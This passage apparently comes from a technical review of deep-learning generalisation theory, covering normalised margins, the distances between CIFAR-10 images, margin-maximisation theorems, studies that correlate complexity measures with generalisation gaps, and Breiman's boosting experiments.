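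so $K\ge\sqrt2\,\gamma/r$. Halving the distance between the two inputs doubles the steepness that the network needs.

This carries over to spectral complexity. The first bracket of $R_A$ is at least $K$, and with $M_i=0$ the correction factor is at least $L^{3/2}$. Therefore

$$\frac{\gamma}{R_A}\;\le\;\frac{r}{\sqrt2\,L^{3/2}}.$$

If the two margins differ, the same limit applies to their average. With ten classes and random labels, any two images have different labels with probability 0.9, even if they are almost identical.

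### Distances between CIFAR-10 images

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) computes how steep a function has to be to fit the true labels of common training sets. It treats each label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and measures a change in output by its largest coordinate. For CIFAR-10, the minimum steepness is 0.364. Two different labels are 1 apart on this measure, so the closest pair of training images with different labels must be $1/0.364=2.75$ apart in Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. That is a typical difference of about 0.05 per pixel value.

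*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) instead measures the distance between two images by the largest difference in any single pixel value. By this measure, the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class.

For an eight-layer network, a distance of 2.75 means $\gamma/R_A$ is at most 0.086. If the images have a typical length of 28, which corresponds to pixel values of around 0.5, the average normalised margin of that pair is at most about 0.7. The general limit from the previous section, which ignores neighbours, was 14.

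If any function is allowed, conflicts between neighbours are the only obstacle. Yang and colleagues give an explicit construction for classes that are at least $2r$ apart. The output for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest example of that class, divided by $r$, and the predicted class is the one with the smallest output. Each output has a slope of at most $1/r$, and on every example the correct class's output is at least 2 below the others. On a finite training set this works for random labels too, with $r$ equal to half the distance between the closest two examples with different labels. The construction does not establish whether an AlexNet can represent such a function with low spectral complexity.

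### How much the distances explain

The neighbour argument gives an upper bound on normalised margins, but trained networks can fall far below it. Finlay and colleagues multiplied the norms of the weight matrices in networks of 9 to 34 layers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and got products between $10^{12}$ and $10^{23}$. The steepest slope they found at any CIFAR-10 test image was 13.7 for an ordinary ResNeXt, a 34-layer convolutional network, and 1.32 for one trained to be smooth. These networks are deeper than AlexNet and use batch normalisation, so the products are not estimates for the 2017 experiment. But fitting the closest pair requires a slope of only 0.364, so most of the product must come from something else.

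Applying the argument to the whole margin distribution also raises a problem. In a network that fits every training image, each image's margin is below $\sqrt2\,K$ times the distance to the nearest image with a different label. Randomising the labels lowers this bound only if the image's nearest neighbour originally had the same label. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbour usually has a different label. A classifier that gives each test image the label of the nearest training image, compared pixel by pixel, is wrong more than half the time. For most images, random labels therefore leave the bound unchanged or raise it.

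The results for noise images in the 2017 experiment support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues guessed that these images lie further apart than photographs. If so, the upper limit on their normalised margins is higher, yet Bartlett and colleagues found smaller normalised margins on them than on photographs with random labels.

CIFAR-100 fits the argument better. Finlay and colleagues found several duplicate images in CIFAR-100 with different labels, and no network can fit both labels of the same image. With those duplicates removed, the closest pair of images with different labels is 0.80 apart, less than a third of the CIFAR-10 distance. CIFAR-100 also had normalised margins about as small as those of random-label CIFAR-10. But we can infer little about 50,000 margins from the distance between one pair of images.

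The argument may be stronger when applied inside the network. It holds at any layer if $r$ is the distance between the two images' features at that layer and $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers. Features that place photographs of the same class close together make true labels easier to fit and random labels harder. But these distances depend on training, so pixel measurements cannot show how large the effect is.

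### Does training find large margins?

An upper limit on the margin matters only if training pushes margins up towards it. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes, turns the weight vector towards the direction with the largest margin, which is the one a support vector machine finds. Lyu and Li (2019) proved a weaker version of this result for deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

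A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by $c>0$ multiplies its outputs by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin in the training set by $\lVert\theta\rVert^L$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of all weights.

The theorem has two further assumptions. The first is that the loss falls off exponentially as the margin grows, which is true of the logistic loss and of cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers. The second is that at some point in training the loss drops below a threshold that guarantees every training example is classified correctly. For cross-entropy, the loss summed over all examples must be below $\ln2$. With 50,000 images, the average loss must be below about 0.000014, so a network can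 classify every training image correctly long before the theorem applies.

Lyu and Li's result for ReLU networks applies to gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also cover ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step size, but only for networks with smooth activations. Bartlett and colleagues trained a ReLU network with SGD, which neither result covers.

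The smallest margin can fall for a while during training, so Lyu and Li work with a smoothed version. For the exponential loss, with margins $m_1,\dots,m_n$, it is

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln(1/S)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-m_i}.$$

The smallest margin dominates the sum $S$, so $\ln(1/S)$ is close to that margin. For example, margins of 5, 6 and 9 give $\ln(1/S)=4.67$, slightly less than 5. The difference is at most $\ln n$, and it becomes negligible after normalisation because the weights grow without limit.

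To see why $\tilde\gamma$ cannot fall once $S<1$, write $N=\lVert\theta\rVert$ for the length of the weight vector and $u=\theta/N$ for its direction. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to its squared speed, which splits into a part that lengthens the weights and a part that turns them:

$$-\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{dN}{dt}\right)^2+N^2\left\lVert\frac{du}{dt}\right\rVert^2.$$

Homogeneity determines how fast the weights lengthen. Since no margin is below $\ln(1/S)$,

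$$N\frac{dN}{dt}=L\sum_i m_ie^{-m_i}\;\ge\;L\,S\ln(1/S).$$

Dividing the first equation by $N\,dN/dt$ and using the second gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\tilde\gamma\;\ge\;L\left\lVert\frac{du}{dt}\right\rVert^2\Big/\frac{d\ln N}{dt}\;\ge\;0.$$

So lengthening the weights never lowers the smoothed margin, and any turn in their direction raises it.

The normalised margin can rise very slowly, and real training runs stop well before any limit. The length of the weights grows only like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$ with training time $t$. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, and after 10,000 epochs its normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still growing. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

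### First-order conditions and the largest margin

Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li also proved that any limiting direction of the weights during training satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. These are first-order conditions, like requiring a derivative to be zero. Here they require the weight vector to be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the smallest margins.

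These conditions guarantee the largest margin for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU units and two inputs, $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second unit then receives no gradient and never changes. The first must classify both inputs alone, and its weights approach the direction $(0,1)$, in which each input has a component of only $\tfrac14$.

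With the weights scaled to give margins of 1, the first unit has incoming weights $(0,2)$ and outgoing weight 2, so the squared length of the weights is 8. Giving each input its own unit achieves the same margins with a squared length of 3.88. Training therefore reaches a normalised margin of $1/8=0.125$ when 0.258 is possible. The result isn't a local optimum, because using the second unit even slightly would shorten the weights. Moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions can make the shortfall arbitrarily large.

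A standard random start leads to this exact situation only about 0.6% of the time, and a wide network has many more units that can help fit the examples. Vardi and colleagues also prove that fully connected networks without nonlinearities always reach the global optimum. They show that a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches at least a local optimum if, in the limit, every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every example. This guarantee fails for convolutional networks, even with two layers, so it doesn't cover AlexNet.

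### Two ways to normalise

The divisor $\lVert\theta\rVert^L$ is not the one in the 2017 bound, but the two are related. A layer's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm, and the product of the Frobenius norms is largest, for a given total length, when all layers are equal. Hence

$$\prod_{i=1}^L\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}{L^{L/2}}.$$

A rise in Lyu and Li's margin therefore raises a lower bound on the margin divided by the product of spectral norms, but this quotient can still fall as long as it stays above the bound. A layer with Frobenius norm 1 can have a spectral norm of 1, if it acts in a single direction, or 0.1, if it acts equally in a hundred. Replacing one such layer with the other leaves Lyu and Li's divisor unchanged but changes the product of spectral norms tenfold. Lyu and Li show that a smoothed margin divided by the product of the Frobenius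 norms also never falls once the loss is small enough, but they have no such result for $R_A$.

Their theorem also tracks only the smallest margin, so unlike the 2017 bound it can depend on a single badly fitted photograph.

### The same theorem covers random labels

Lyu and Li's theorem does not assume that the labels are correct, so once the loss is low enough, gradient flow raises the smoothed margin with either true or random labels. Lyu and Li cite the fact that convolutional networks can fit random labels as evidence that their assumption of a perfect fit is realistic.

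So gradient descent's general tendency towards large margins cannot explain the separation between true and random labels. In the idealised setting of the theorem, the difference must come from the largest margin that the images and labels allow, or from how far short of it training stops. Together with the inequality above, the neighbour argument shows that the largest possible value of Lyu and Li's normalised margin is at most $r/(\sqrt2\,L^{L/2})$, where $r$ is the distance between the closest two training images with different labels. With random labels, the two closest images in the whole training set have different labels with probability 9/10.

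Training may also fall further short of the largest possible margin for one labelling than for the other, because a KKT point for one might be much worse than a KKT point for the other. Ordinary training evidently doesn't always reach the largest margin the data permit, since a later section describes networks that were forced to have large normalised margins on small sets of randomly labelled images.

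### A measure computed from the labels

For one kind of network, theory shows how much larger the weights have to grow to fit random labels. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) studied very wide two-layer ReLU networks with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. They fixed the second layer's weights at random signs and trained the first layer by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from small random weights.

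The analysis depends on an $n\times n$ matrix $H$ that records how similar the training images are to such a network. If all images have length 1,

$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i^\top x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

An image's entry with itself is 1/2, and the entry for two images at right angles is 0. With $y$ as the vector of all $n$ labels, Arora and colleagues proved that the test error of the trained network is, with high probability, at most

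$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. The width of the network does not appear in the main term, and one can compute it without training anything.

Up to small errors, the first-layer weights move a distance of at most $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ from their starting point. Networks that stay within a given distance of the start form a class with limited Rademacher complexity, which yields the bound. A network that fits labels of $\pm1$ exactly has a margin of 1 on every example. Dividing that margin by the distance moved gives a kind of normalised margin, with the initial weights as the reference. This normalised margin is smaller for labels that require more movement.

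Two images are enough to show the effect. If $x_1^\top x_2=0.99$, they are 0.14 apart and $H_{12}=0.473$. With equal labels,

$$y^\top H^{-1}y=\frac{2}{0.5+0.473}=2.06,$$

and with opposite labels it is $2/(0.5-0.473)$, or 73.3 before rounding. The limit on the distance moved rises from 1.4 to 8.6.

For more images, let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of $H$, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues. Then

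$$y^\top H^{-1}y=\sum_i\frac{(v_i^\top y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Labels can be fitted with a small change in the weights if they line up with eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues, which are roughly the patterns that similar images share. The eigenvalues also determine the speed of training. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, so patterns with small eigenvalues take longest to fit. This accounts for Zhang and colleagues' observation that random labels take longer to fit.

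For random labels, the average value of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of $1/\lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. Every diagonal entry of $H$ is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2, their reciprocals average at least 2, and the sum is at least $2n$. Putting $2n$ into the main term gives 2, so the bound is vacuous at any sample size. If the labels are instead a linear function $\beta^\top x$ of the image, $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is at most $3\lVert\beta\rVert$ for any $n$, and the main term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

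Real labels are not linear functions of pixels, so Arora and colleagues tested the measure on the first two classes of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST. They used 10,000 training images from each dataset and networks with 10,000 hidden units. The true labels lined up well with the top eigenvectors, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. The measure rose as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, and its trend nearly matched that of the test error. They also constructed labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and training on these was slow, as the theory predicts.

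The theory does not cover the experiment. The result on training speed requires the width to grow at least like $n^7$, where $n$ is the number of training images. For 10,000 images that is $10^{28}$, leaving out other factors. In networks that wide, each unit's weights barely move, and the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. The experiment's AlexNet, trained on ten classes with cross-entropy, has many trained layers, and its features can change substantially.

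The measure also depends only on the images and labels, so it has the same value for every wide two-layer network trained on the same data. This makes it useful for comparing labellings, but not for predicting which of those networks will generalise better.

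## Correlational studies: do normalised margins rank networks by generalisation?

Unlike Arora and colleagues' measure, normalised margins depend on the trained weights, so they could in principle predict which of several networks trained on the same data will generalise best.

In a ranking test, researchers train many networks on the same true labels, vary hyperparameters such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate, and check whether a complexity measure puts the networks in order of their generalisation gaps. The random-label comparison instead changes the labels and keeps the network design and training method the same. The generalisation gaps in a ranking test usually differ much less than those between true and random labels.

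Hyperparameters can change the size of the weights for reasons unrelated to how hard the labels are to fit. These effects cancel when the two networks being compared share all their hyperparameters, but not when depth or learning rate differs. A measure can therefore pass the random-label test and still rank networks badly.

### Margins at several layers

The best early result came from a different kind of normalised margin. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, treated the features at a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network. They then estimated how far those features would have to move before the network's answer changed. For the correct class $i$ and its closest rival $j$, the estimate is

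$$d=\frac{f_i-f_j}{\lVert\nabla f_i-\nabla f_j\rVert},$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two outputs and the gradients are taken with respect to the features. If the margin is 2 and the difference between the outputs changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, $d$ is 0.5. The formula is exact for linear functions and approximate for others. It uses the slope at the example itself, whereas the product of spectral norms is a limit on the slope anywhere.

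These distances still depend on the scale of the features. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's doesn't change a ReLU network's outputs, but it doubles the distances measured in the features between those layers. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the square root of the features' total variation, which is the sum of the coordinates' variances over the training set. That square root also doubles, so the ratio stays the same.

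They left out misclassified images and summarised each layer's distribution by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles and two outer limits that exclude outliers. Using four layers, including the input, gave 20 numbers per network. They then predicted the generalisation gap with a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers. The table shows the regression's adjusted $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in the gap that it accounts for, with a penalty for using more numbers. The networks were 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 ResNets for CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets for CIFAR-100.

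| Margins used | Numbers per network | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 20 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 20 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 5 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output only, spectrally normalised | 5 | 0.73 | not computed | not computed |

The last row uses the normalised margins of the 2017 theorem. On convolutional networks held out from the regression, the score was 0.90 with all 20 numbers and 0.70 with spectrally normalised margins. Jiang and colleagues did not compute the spectral version for ResNets because it was unclear how the bound should treat skip connections.

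A score of 0.73 is respectable for five statistics of a single distribution. But the regression could give each coefficient either sign, so a measure that falls as the gap grows could score as well as one that rises. The score therefore shows that spectrally normalised margins carry information about the gap, but not that larger margins go with smaller gaps.

Jiang and colleagues illustrated how their own margins relate to generalisation with three networks whose test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The best network generally had larger margins than the worst at the hidden layers, but slightly smaller ones at the input layer. This fits poorly with the idea of the margin as a safety distance, because the margin comes closest to measuring such a distance at the input layer.

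The choice of networks probably also made the regression fit better. The worst of those three networks was trained with 20% of its labels corrupted, and the convolutional set included others like it. The hyperparameters that Jiang and colleagues list account for all 216 networks, so it is unclear how many had corrupted labels. Strong weight decay kept some networks from fitting their training images, which narrowed the gap by raising training error. The gaps on CIFAR-100 ranged from 1 to 75 points, and a wide range makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach. All the networks within each set had the same depth.

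### Networks that differ only in their initial weights

Banburski and colleagues tested ranking under favourable conditions. They trained 100 networks of their five-layer design to distinguish cars from birds in CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images. The networks differed only in the standard deviation of their random initial weights, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05.

As in their random-label comparison, they divided the margins by a product of layer norms and ranked them from smallest to largest. The area under the resulting curve is the sum of the normalised margins, so for a fixed number of images it is proportional to their average. When they sorted the networks by area into ten groups of ten, the groups with larger areas had lower average test error. Networks with more images whose margins were within 0.01 of the network's smallest had higher average test error.

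The 2017 bound gives a reason to use the average margin. If the threshold $\bar\gamma$ is above every normalised margin and the network fits all its training images, the earlier ramp-loss calculation shows that the bound depends on the margins only through their average. Of two networks with the same $C$, the one with the larger average then has the lower bound. Banburski and colleagues used a simpler divisor than $R_A$, but the same reasoning applies to any divisor that gives a bound of this form.

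They claim only that normalised margins can rank different solutions reached by one architecture, and their result supports this. They report no correlation coefficient, and they average over groups of ten, which hides how far individual networks depart from the trend. The networks with larger initial weights also had higher test error. Large initial weights may make the trained weights larger, which would increase the divisor. The initialisation could then lower the normalised margins and raise the test error through separate mechanisms.

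### Rank correlation over seven hyperparameters

For this reason, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* warns against drawing conclusions from changes in only one or two hyperparameters. It varied seven, with three values each: batch size, dropout (which switches off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. This gave $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Five runs of the whole set, and one on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

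Every network was trained until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the training set better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

The first score is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Then

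$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, an unrelated one about 0 and a completely reversed one −1. With no ties, a $\tau$ of −0.5 means 75% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

A measure can get a high $\tau$ just by tracking one hyperparameter. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this set, so a measure that depended on depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. The second score, $\Psi$, is designed to make this harder. It computes $\tau$ within each group of three networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, averages over the groups for that hyperparameter, and then averages the seven results. The same measure gets a $\Psi$ of 0.11.

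The study computed more than 40 measures. The table lists the main ones that involve margins or spectral norms, with two others for comparison. Each of the last three columns shows the average $\tau$ when only that column's hyperparameter changes.

| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Depth | Dropout | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.482 | −0.909 | −0.724 | −0.722 |
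| Product divided by margin | −0.570 | −0.456 | −0.907 | −0.782 | −0.702 |
| Full spectral bound | −0.576 | −0.508 | −0.908 | −0.845 | −0.721 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 | −0.593 | 0.234 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.049 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.762 |

The spectral measures rank the networks backwards. The full bound puts about 79% of pairs in the wrong order, and its score is negative for each of the seven hyperparameters. The scores hardly varied over the five runs, so chance does not explain the result. On SVHN, the full bound had a $\tau$ of −0.628.

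This "full spectral bound" is a version for convolutional networks that Pitas and colleagues derived from Neyshabur and colleagues' PAC-Bayes proof, rather than the exact 2017 theorem. Its main terms are those of the single-number spectral measure given earlier, so its correction factor differs from the one in $R_A$. Using zero as the reference instead of the initial weights improves $\tau$ only to −0.537.

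The path norm adds up the contributions of all paths through the network. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds in an input of ones and sums the outputs. Sharpness here is high if a small relative change to the weights can push the training error above 10%. The $\Psi$ of sharpness is slightly better than the 0.487 from ranking networks by their true generalisation gaps plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02.

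The sign of the inverse margin's scores is in doubt. The main text gives the positive scores in the table above, while the appendix gives the same numbers with every sign reversed. The positive scores are probably correct. Dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin should move each hyperparameter's score in the direction of the inverse margin's score, and all seven scores move in the direction the main text's signs imply. The appendix row may contain the margin instead of its inverse. The relationship is weak in either case. A $\tau$ of 0.124 means that raw margins put about 56% of pairs in the right order.

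### Which part of the spectral bound fails

Differences in depth are one reason a measure can separate true from random labels but fail to rank these networks correctly. The networks have between 7 and 25 convolutional layers. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms would be 128 for the shallowest networks and about 34 million for the deepest. The deepest networks would need margins about 260,000 times larger to compensate, but the common stopping point keeps raw margins broadly similar. Deeper networks therefore get a much worse value, although they usually have a smaller generalisation gap. This problem doesn't arise when comparing AlexNets trained on true and random labels, because they have the same number of layers.

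The scores fit this account. Dividing the product by the margin changes $\tau$ only from −0.559 to −0.570, so the product determines almost the whole ranking.

Depth accounts for only part of the failure. The study also replaced the product of squared spectral norms, $P$, with $d\,P^{1/d}$ for a network of depth $d$. This removes most of the growth with depth and changes the score for depth from −0.909 to 0.909. The scores for the other six hyperparameters don't change, because the two quantities order networks of equal depth in the same way. All six are negative, and $\Psi$ is still −0.223. In this set, more dropout and higher learning rates tended to reduce the gap but were associated with larger spectral norms.

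The rest of the bound does better. The sum over layers of

$$\frac{\lVert A_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^2}$$

is the part closest to the 2017 correction factor. Its $\Psi$ is 0.243, with positive scores for batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. So most of the damage comes from the product of spectral norms, which is probably also what separated true from random labels in the 2017 experiment.

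### Common causes

Even a strong positive correlation would not explain why the measure and the gap vary together. A higher learning rate might lower the measure, which in turn lowers the gap, or it might lower both separately. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* proposes a conditional-independence test to help distinguish these cases.

For a pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which has the higher value of the measure, and let $V_g$ record in the same way which has the larger gap. Choose a set $S$ of up to two hyperparameters and write $U_S$ for their values in the two networks. The score is

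$$\mathcal K(\mu)=\min_{|S|\le2}\frac{I(V_\mu;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap once we know the hyperparameters in $S$. The numerator is how much knowing $V_\mu$ reduces that uncertainty. The score is between 0 and 1. It takes the minimum over $S$ because a link between $V_\mu$ and the gap that disappears once we know, say, both networks' depth may be due to depth alone.

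Surprisingly, the full spectral bound has the highest score of any measure, 0.056, followed by sharpness at 0.054. The inverse margin scores 0.005, and random numbers score less than 0.001. The spectral bound can score this high because mutual information ignores direction. A measure that put every pair in the wrong order would be perfectly informative, since one could reverse it. Much of the spectral bound's information also comes from depth. Its ratio falls from 0.254 with no hyperparameters known to 0.118 when the depths are known.

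A high score on this test does not establish that spectral norms affect generalisation in either direction. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* points out that when the test conditions on only two hyperparameters, the others can still be common causes of the measure and the generalisation gap. Conditioning on all seven would reduce the mutual information to zero for every measure, even one that influenced the gap.

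### Averages and worst cases

The sum of norm ratios scores −0.898 for depth, so someone who used it to choose between a shallow and a deep network would almost always choose wrongly. This failure is not apparent from its average score, $\Psi$, which is a mildly encouraging 0.243. The product of Frobenius norms divided by the margin behaves similarly, with a $\Psi$ of 0.130 and a depth score of −0.907.

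*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* argues that a theory of generalisation should hold under every change it is meant to cover, and scores each measure by its worst case. The study trained 10 networks from different random starts for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). An *environment* is a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, such as two blocks of depth instead of three. Each environment gives 100 comparisons between individual networks.

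A measure's sign-error in an environment is the weighted share of comparisons in which the measure ranks the two networks in the wrong order. Random guessing would give 0.5. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all environments.

The robust sign-error was 1 for all 24 measures in the study, which means that each measure had at least one environment where it was wrong in every comparison that counted. These measures included the inverse margin, the product of spectral norms with and without the margin, and two versions of the spectral bound.

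Pooling the environments hides some of these failures. When the study combined all comparisons between, for example, two and three blocks into one environment, regardless of the other hyperparameters, the worst sign-error of several measures, including the path norm divided by the margin, fell well below 1. The networks and measures were the same, but successes under some settings now offset failures under others.

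The worst-case criterion is harsh because a measure that fails in one environment gets the same score as one that fails in all of them, so the study also reports averages and 90th percentiles. Some failures could also be noise, since a test set of 10,000 images measures the generalisation gap imprecisely. The study therefore gives less weight to comparisons between networks with similar gaps, and its formula ignores differences below about two percentage points. Width had little effect on the gap, so only 328 of the 4,000 environments for width remain.

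The results also depended on what changed between networks. Most measures correctly predicted that a larger training set reduces the gap, although some products of norms grew with the number of examples. On CIFAR-10, most measures failed to predict the effect of changing depth, while on SVHN alone the path norm ranked every change in depth correctly. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed, which is hard to reconcile with the spectral scores of about −0.7 in the earlier study. However, most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of the later ones did. On average over all environments, spectral measures did poorly in both studies.

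The study also tested whether each measure could predict the size of the gap. It fitted a formula $a\,\mu+b$ for each measure $\mu$, with the same $a$ and $b$ in every environment, and judged the formula by its worst error. Unlike the regression on margins at several layers, this fit required $a\ge0$, so a measure that consistently fell as the gap grew could not predict well through a negative coefficient. Many measures still beat a constant guess, with path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures among the best. A measure can therefore fail in at least one environment and still be informative in many others.

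To show why a valid bound might behave like this, the study considers a support vector machine whose test error has a bound that depends on the length of its weight vector. That length reflects how the training rule and the data interact, and it may track test error well as long as the rule and the data stay much the same. But scaling up the vector after training changes the bound without changing any prediction. The length can therefore be useful evidence of good generalisation without being a cause of it.

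### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, propose a less demanding test than large changes such as quadrupling the depth. If a small change to the training method barely affects test error, a measure of generalisation should barely change either. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and computed the path norm with and without dividing it by the margin.

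| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path-norm measures as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Start near $10^5$ and fall steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near $10^{-1}$, with no steady trend |
| Adam | 0.001 | Start between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fall by four orders of magnitude |

Test error stayed at a similar level in all three cases. Dividing by the margin did not solve the problem. With SGD, it lowered the values about tenfold but left the trend much the same.

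The measures also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. With SGD, the path norm and its margin-normalised version drifted down, while with Adam at the same learning rate both kept rising. In the 2017 experiment, the distribution of spectrally normalised margins settled during training, but the plot covered only one optimiser and one learning rate.

Zhang and Louis then corrupted increasing shares of the labels. The path norm's trend with increasing label noise reversed when they changed Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, so the norm must move in the wrong direction at one of the two rates. The path norm was among the better measures in the rankings above, so a good average rank correlation evidently does not guarantee a sensible response to label noise.

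Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should change when a different optimiser finds a function with different test error. They object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when test error does not. To quantify this, they define an instability score, which is the variation in a measure among runs with nearly equal test error, minus the part due to random seeds. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures all score high. Weight counts score about zero, but they are also the same for true and random labels, so stability alone is of little use.

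Their clearest example is a proof that, for networks with normalisation layers, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with a suitable exponentially growing learning rate. The growing schedule can produce far larger weights, which inflate any measure based on their raw size. This objection is weaker against normalised margins because the two large ranking studies merged batch normalisation into the preceding layer, which cancels the extra scale before any norm is computed.

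Some measures fail in the opposite way. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, a PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights' distance from zero had a $\Psi$ of 0.360, well above any spectral measure. Zhang and Louis found that its values were nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors differed clearly. They also found that measures of this type typically do not respond to corrupted labels. A bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data did follow both label corruption and dataset difficulty in their work. However, like Arora and colleagues' measure, it does not use the trained weights, so it cannot compare training methods.

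## Experiments that change the margin directly

To test whether margins affect generalisation or only correlate with it, researchers have to change the margins and measure the effect on test error. Breiman (1999) did this for boosting in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, long before anyone defined a spectrally normalised margin.

### Breiman's larger margins

Schapire and colleagues had explained the success of AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, by the large margins it produces. Breiman designed a variant called arc-gv that makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. The two algorithms differ only in how much each new tree's vote counts. Let $e$ be the tree's edge, which is the weighted share of training examples it gets right minus the weighted share it gets wrong, and let $m$ be the smallest margin so far. The weight of the tree's vote is

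$$\text{AdaBoost: }\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+e}{1-e},\qquad\text{arc-gv: }\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+e}{1-e}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+m}{1-m}.$$

If a tree has edge $e=0.4$ and the smallest margin achieved so far is $m=0.3$, AdaBoost gives the tree a weight of 0.42 and arc-gv gives it 0.11. Arc-gv gives a tree positive weight only if its edge exceeds the smallest margin achieved so far.

Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost over the whole training set, but its test error was higher in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was "not complete", and suspected that trying "too hard to make the margins larger" leads to overfitting.

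In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment with 500 trees of 16 leaves each. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. The two OCR datasets contain pairs of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost (%) | Test error, arc-gv (%) | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
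|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 | 7.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| OCR, 1 and 7 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| OCR, 4 and 9 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
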